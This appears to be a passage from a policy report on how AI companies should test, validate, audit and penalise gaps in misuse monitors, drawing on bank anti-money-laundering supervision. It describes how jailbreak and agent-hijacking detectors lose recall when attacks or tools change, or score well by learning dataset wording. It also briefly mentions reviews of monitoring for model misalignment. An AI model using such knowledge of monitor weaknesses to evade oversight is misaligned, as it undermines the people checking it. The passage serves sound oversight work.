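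A recall figure from before a monitor is updated may be badly wrong afterwards. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of examples, and the researchers replaced 200 of the 1,600 examples with ones showing a kind of attack that it missed. On Llama 3, it went from catching almost none of those attacks to catching all of them, while its average recall for the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, another model, the same change didn't help with the targeted attack and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

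They also rebuilt MTK about 50 times per model with different random choices. The published version had the highest average AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason, but a company that tests only one build may have one that scored well by chance.

These experiments used older models and published jailbreaks, and the attackers did not adapt to the detectors. Newer monitors may well do better, but adaptive attackers would make the results worse. With any detector, a high AUROC does not guarantee high recall at a strict threshold.

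In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied a related problem, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of somebody's AI agent. Here the user is the victim instead of the offender, but the detectors face the same difficulty with rare cases. In the eleven earlier evaluations the researchers examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations tested the detectors at a lower share.

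They then tried this themselves. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real. If attacks were as rare as misuse in the running example, about one alert in 25,000 would be real. The share of alerts that were real also depended on which harmless sessions they included. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions that looked suspicious, so a developer could triple the figure just by choosing easier cases.

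Detectors can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. When Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another, all five did no better than guessing. Yet one had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on different parts of the second collection. It had apparently learned the wording used by the researchers who built that collection, since five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no harmless session. A monitoring prompt from Meta, which has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request, did much better than guessing on the second collection, with an AUROC of 0.93 and no training on either collection. But if the prompt ran on an open model, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate.

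New tools can also change how well a detector works. The researchers simulated new tools by hiding the names of tools the agents used. When about half were unfamiliar, the detector that had ranked sessions best lost its lead, and when all were unfamiliar, it was the worst of the three compared. Its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. One of the two collections was artificial, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but a company that gives its agents new tools should not assume last month's best detector is still the best.

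### What a sound claim looks like

After all this, a company can't honestly say that its monitor "works" or "catches 90% of misuse". It can make a narrower claim that others could check. For the company in the example, one might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Users seeking help to break into networks without permission |
| Dates | October 1 to 31, 2026 |
| Traffic | The app and the developer service, which carry 96% of conversations; contractors are not included |
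| Recall on test cases | 86% to 93%, from 300 cases |
| Recall on outside cases | 46% to 88%, from 20 cases |
| False positive rate | 0.1%, measured on real users' conversations |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027, or the next change to the model, the classifier or the tools it can use |

The company should keep the two recall figures separate. If the monitor catches 90% of the test cases but only 70% of the cases that outsiders found, the most likely explanations are that real offenders use methods missing from the test set, or that outsiders mostly hear about the offenders who got through. An average of 80% would hide this gap, which is the most useful finding because the company can now read the six outside cases the monitor missed and write new test cases from them.

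The company should also report the false positive rate alongside recall, since any monitor can catch every case by flagging everyone. Real biological weapons cases are extremely rare, so the company may have no outside cases to measure against. If so, it should say that and report only the test results, instead of using the figure for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has made one public claim that comes fairly close to this standard. In 2025 it predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its biological safeguards would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The prediction is specific about the threat and its frequency, so events could prove it wrong. In February 2026 the company reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in at least the previous six months. It also admitted that fixing the ones its testers had found privately took longer than it had hoped.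 The prediction would be stronger with an end date and an estimate of how likely Anthropic would be to hear about a public jailbreak.

Companies are more likely to leave out the expiry date than any other part, because they would rather quote an old good result than a new uncertain one. The neglected detector in the JailbreaksOverTime experiment got much worse within nine months, although the attackers weren't trying to evade it. Three months is a reasonable limit for a monitor that attackers are actively trying to evade. If the company hasn't repeated the tests by then, it should say that it no longer knows the monitor's recall.

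## Who should check the monitor, and against what standard?

A company that writes the claim about its own monitor can also pick a generous expiry date and decide what counts as a miss, so someone with less to gain has to check the claim. Banks have long had to organise such checks. The fullest American description of how to do it is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator that supervises TD Bank.

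### Builders, validators and auditors

The guidance covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, from a credit score to a machine learning model that looks for launderers. It divides the work among three groups:

- **Owners** develop the model, use it and answer for its performance.
- **Validators** test it. They should not be responsible for building or using the model, and should have no stake in whether it passes.
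- **Internal auditors** check that the validators did their work properly and on time, and that somebody acted on the results. They report to the board and don't repeat the tests.

Suppose an AI company's cyber team builds a new classifier and measures its recall at 90%. A validator writes 300 new test cases and measures 75%. The team's figure was higher because it had tested the classifier on cases much like its training data. The validator can then block the release, or allow the classifier only to flag cases for review. Six months later, an auditor takes a list of releases from the company's servers and finds two that no validator saw. The builders wouldn't have reported this because they had skipped validation, and the validators wouldn't have because they didn't know there was anything to test.

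Validators need incentives, competence and influence. The guidance suggests tying their pay to the quality of their reviews, and giving control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. TD Bank's internal auditors and consultants were competent enough to find the gaps in its monitoring, but lacked the influence to make the bank close them.

The guidance also warns that people who use a model rarely challenge results that benefit them. This is a serious problem for misuse monitors because product managers hear from customers who were wrongly blocked and press for fewer false positives, while hardly anybody complains about a missed case. Nearly all the pressure inside the company is therefore to flag less, and validators have to push the other way.

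### The American standard for models

Under the 2011 guidance, validation has three parts. First, validators examine whether the design makes sense, for example whether a classifier trained on English text will work for users who write in 50 languages. Second, they keep monitoring the model in use, checking that its inputs are complete and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare its results with another model's and study how often staff override it, because frequent overrides often mean the model needs rebuilding. Third, they compare its outputs with what happened.

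The third part is the hardest for transaction monitoring. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) applied the guidance to anti-money laundering systems. It recognised that banks have little information about outcomes and may need other tests. It allowed banks to accept more alerts to catch more crime. It also allowed them to make minor changes to a model without revalidating all of it, because criminals change their methods.

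Under the 2021 statement, a simple tool that flags transactions over a set value probably did not count as a model. Banks were still supposed to review their thresholds periodically and have someone independent validate the monitoring system.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced both documents with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the three parts of validation but is looser in several ways.

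| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Possible if data are lacking, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other controls |
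| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse *financial* consequences |
| Fixed rules without statistical theory | Not named | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not named | Excluded |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

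Because of these exclusions, the guidance covers only part of a modern monitor. It covers a machine learning model that ranks alerts, but not a language model that reads those alerts and writes a recommendation. It probably also excludes a rule that generates the alerts by flagging cash deposits above a fixed amount. Many of TD Bank's worst failures involved rules it had switched off and payments it never screened, so even perfect validation of its models would not have fixed them.

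The regulators excluded generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Detailed guidance on it could be obsolete within a year. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, and the guidance tells banks to decide for themselves what controls the excluded tools need. But rapid change is also the main reason to check a misuse monitor, so an AI company can adopt the division of labour in these documents and ignore the exclusions.

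A standard for misuse monitors should also define risk differently, by counting harm to other people. A bank that misses a payment to a terrorist may lose nothing unless the authorities find out, and the same is true of an AI company that misses a weapons case. If the standard counts only harm to the company, validators could correctly conclude that a nearly useless monitor poses little risk.

### A signature every April

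New York has a binding rule instead of guidance. Its financial regulator, NYDFS, investigated several institutions and blamed the weaknesses in their monitoring on poor oversight by senior managers. In response, it issued Part 504, which took effect in January 2017 and covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters.

The programme requirements, reproduced by Justia, address several of the failures described earlier. An institution must identify every source of relevant data and check that the data reach the monitor complete and accurate, which did not happen at Commonwealth Bank. It must test the system from end to end, before and after launch, including how it codes transactions. It must also regularly check that its rules and thresholds are still relevant, and fund the programme properly. If something needs major improvement, the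 institution must document the problem and its plan to fix it, and NYDFS may inspect those documents.

The board or a senior officer must certify by April 15 each year that the programme complies. The signatories state that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance. The institution keeps the supporting records for five years.

The first draft of the rule was tougher than the final version, as NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows. The draft warned of criminal penalties for an officer who filed a false certification. It also banned institutions from changing their systems to reduce the number of suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review alerts. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction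 Monitoring* (2016) explains that the ban would have stopped institutions from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives.

NYDFS was right to drop the ban, since a bank that can't correct a bad threshold wastes its reviewers' time. But given complete freedom, a bank like TD Bank would cut alerts to save money. A middle course would let a company cut alerts only after estimating, from a below-the-line sample, how many real cases the change would miss. The person who signs the certification would then be responsible for that estimate.

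NYDFS enforces the certifications. In 2022 it penalised Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading firm, partly for an inadequate monitoring system and an "improper" certification, according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*. The $30 million penalty also covered cybersecurity failures, and the firm had to hire an independent consultant, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood Crypto fined $30M by NYDFS for Bank Secrecy / AML issues*. The case shows that a false certification can be expensive, but not that institutions that certify miss less laundering, which nobody has the data to settle.

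A yes-or-no certification can also discourage officers from looking for gaps. An officer who finds a gap in March has to report that the programme doesn't comply or sign something false, while one who didn't look hard enough to find it can sign in good conscience. The "all steps necessary" wording is meant to prevent this. An AI company's certification should instead list what the monitor covers, how well it performed in tests and which gaps remain open, so that an officer can sign it honestly even when the results are poor.

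### Judging programmes by their results

FinCEN wants to move federal supervision away from checklists. In April it proposed *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) to replace a 2024 proposal, which it has withdrawn. An independent audit function would remain a basic part of every programme, as the law requires.

The proposal separates a programme's design from its daily operation. FinCEN (2026) hopes this will stop examiners from confusing design failures with operational ones. Once a bank has designed its programme properly and set it up, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action or significant supervisory action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it (Subject to Inquiry, *Old Wine, New Bottles*, 2026). The same limit would apply to the federal bank regulators, who would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain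 actions.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on June 9, 2026, according to the accounting firm BDO. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other regulators in April, published a matching proposal in July, and the rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

To see the case for the change, suppose one bank has lost the training records of 30 employees, but its monitor catches most of the launderers who try to use the bank. Another has perfect paperwork but hasn't updated its monitoring rules in ten years. An examiner with a checklist would criticise the first bank and pass the second. FinCEN (2026) calls this a "check-the-box" exercise and wants banks to spend the effort on their riskiest customers instead.

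Existing supervision can also reward firms for filing more reports. NYDFS noted that Robinhood Crypto's alerts for cryptocurrency had led to only two suspicious activity reports in the period covered by its 2019 examination. Sarah Beth Felix, a former bank compliance officer quoted by Thomson Reuters, concluded that the number of reports is an indicator of effectiveness, "like it or not". Two reports may well have been too few. But a firm that expects to be judged on the number has a reason to report activity it doesn't find suspicious, as the crying wolf model predicts.

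The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure effectiveness. A bank can't calculate its recall, judging it by the number of reports it files encourages defensive filing, and the authorities seldom tell banks which reports helped. Without a checklist, examiners have to use their judgement, yet FinCEN wants to ensure that examiners and auditors "do not substitute their subjective judgment" for the bank's own reasonable design. A weak programme that looks sensible on paper could therefore pass examinations for years.

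McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* lists failures that would still count as serious, such as processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered and data problems that materially impair the bank's ability to manage its risks. The failures at TD Bank and Commonwealth Bank would both have met this test, but only after somebody knew how large the gaps were. Supervision is most useful earlier, while a problem still looks small. If regulators have to show a systemic failure before they can press a bank to fix something, they will more often act late. The consultancy K2 Integrity expects the results to depend as much on how supervisors apply the rule as on its text.

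In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited supervisory lookbacks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The new rules set a higher threshold for formal criticism and leave banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). American bank supervision in 2026 is therefore a less demanding model for AI companies to copy than it was a few years ago.

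Still, judging monitors by results suits AI companies better than banks. An AI company can run known cases of misuse through its live system, whereas a bank would have to invent customers with months of plausible payments. Outsiders can check the AI company's result, unlike a bank's general assurance that its programme is effective.

FinCEN's separation of design from operation fits AI less well than banking. A classifier may be well designed for one model and inadequate for the next, even if the company runs it perfectly. Banks would build national priorities into their programmes, but the government has to update those priorities only once every four years. Approval of a misuse monitor's design should expire with each major model release.

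### Who checks AI companies?

Much of what the public knows about misuse monitors comes from the companies that run them. Their risk reports can be candid, but the writers can't disclose a weakness they don't know about, such as the gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its contractors. Readers also can't tell what the writers chose to leave out.

Outside reviewers can help with both problems. In October 2026 METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review concerns harm that the models might do on their own initiative, not misuse by customers. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's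 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A review can also lead to fixes. When Rein and Kaufman began testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

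The law adds some obligations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. They must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act places an office for overseeing AI developers inside NYDFS, the regulator that enforces Part 504. The European Union's AI Act gives authorities the most access of the three. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can fine a company that refuses access.

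In September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as adequate control.

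| | Bank supervisors | Invited reviewers such as METR | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can demand records | See what the company agrees to show | Will depend on their contracts and the new standards |
| Independence | The bank doesn't choose them | The company decides whether to invite them | The company hires them |
| Power | Can impose penalties and order repairs | Can publish criticism and persuade | No legal power of their own |

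Bank supervisors' access is stronger than it looks in the table, because they can punish a bank for withholding information. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay NYDFS $50 million for doing so. Morrison Foerster notes that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not for the underlying conduct. A reviewer who depends on an AI company's goodwill can do no more than complain if the company withholds something.

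Access alone doesn't ensure that a company will make repairs. TD Bank put them off for years, even though its regulator could see far more than METR can. The record of outside reviews at AI companies is too short to tell whether those companies will respond any better than TD Bank did once a repair becomes expensive.

Audits can still work if the companies hire their own auditors, since banks also pay their internal auditors and consultants. The audit's scope may matter more. Under the 2011 bank guidance, the bank agrees on a written scope with any outside firm. An auditor whose scope covered only Anthropic's app and developer service could have approved the biological classifiers while none applied to contractors. The accord's standards should therefore let auditors use the records of the servers that run the models to choose which routes to test. Auditors should also write some test cases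 themselves, keep those cases secret, and see every problem that validators have raised but managers have not fixed.

An annual audit of the monitor would be too slow, because if a company changes its classifiers every month, the audited version may be out of use before the auditor finishes the report. It would be better to audit the release process once a year and test the live monitor without warning several times in between. Auditors would also need to read users' conversations and working jailbreaks, which are dangerous to leak. They could do most of this work on the company's premises, with codes in place of users' names, and publish a summary.

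The remaining weakness is a lack of power to act on what these checks find. Someone inside the company must be able to hold back a release when a validator finds a serious problem, and the auditor should report to the board whenever managers overrule that person. If the board does nothing, the auditor needs permission to tell the government.

### What should the authorities punish?

Fining a company for every case of misuse it misses would partly punish bad luck, though it seems fair because the misses are what hurt people. Even a monitor with excellent recall misses some cases, and for the rarest harms, which company has the attacker is largely luck. The crying wolf model also suggests that heavy fines for misses would lead companies to report nearly everyone, and a company could avoid fines by blocking all questions about biology. No fine could match the damage from a successful biological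 attack.

Fining companies for poor process makes the penalty depend less on luck, and an inspector can check the process before anyone gets hurt. But it can lead to the box-ticking that FinCEN complains about. A long list of duties also makes it hard to separate minor failures, such as a missing training record, from serious ones, such as a monitor that nobody has switched on. The list should be short and closely tied to the monitor's performance. A company should have to monitor every route, test the monitor regularly, repair serious gaps by a deadline and stop quoting expired results.

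Concealment is the easiest of the three to condemn, but punishing it too harshly on its own can discourage companies from looking for gaps, because a company can't conceal a gap it never looked for. Suppose a company's monitoring has a gap that the authorities have a 20% chance of finding, and looking for it would cost the company $500,000. The table shows the company's expected costs under three systems of fines, excluding repairs.

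| Fines | Company doesn't look | Looks and hides the gap | Looks and reports the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for any gap | $2 million | $2.5 million | $10.5 million |
| $50 million for a hidden gap, $10 million for any other | $2 million | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |
| The same, but nothing for a gap the company reports | $2 million | $10.5 million | $0.5 million |

Under the first system, the cheapest choice for the company is not to look for gaps in its monitor. Raising the fine for concealment fivefold makes hiding a gap much more expensive, but not looking is still cheapest. Searching for a gap makes financial sense only when the company can report one without a fine.

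In general, let *q* be the chance that the authorities find the gap, *k* the cost of looking, and *U*, *C* and *R* the fines for an unnoticed, a concealed and a reported gap. Looking and reporting is the cheapest choice when

*k* + *R* < *qU* and *R* < *qC*

Even the third system fails if gaps are uncommon. Suppose only one company in ten has a gap. A company that doesn't look for one then faces an expected $200,000 in fines, which is less than the $500,000 cost of looking. The authorities therefore have to require the search and fine companies that skip it. Leniency for reported gaps also needs a deadline, or a company could report the same gap every year and never repair it. After the deadline, an open gap counts as poor process.

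Existing laws do parts of this. California's act sensibly penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents and failures to follow the company's own framework, but not missed misuse as such. However, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the act's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs even the smallest of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving misleading information and refusing access. EU fines are therefore more likely to influence a large company's budget.

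Penalties should also rise for repeat offenders. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, $125 million for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster. An earlier FinCEN action had cost the firm $14.5 million. A company that finds a gap, reports it and closes it on time should pay little or nothing, but one that leaves a gap open after an auditor points it out should pay far more than the repair would have cost.
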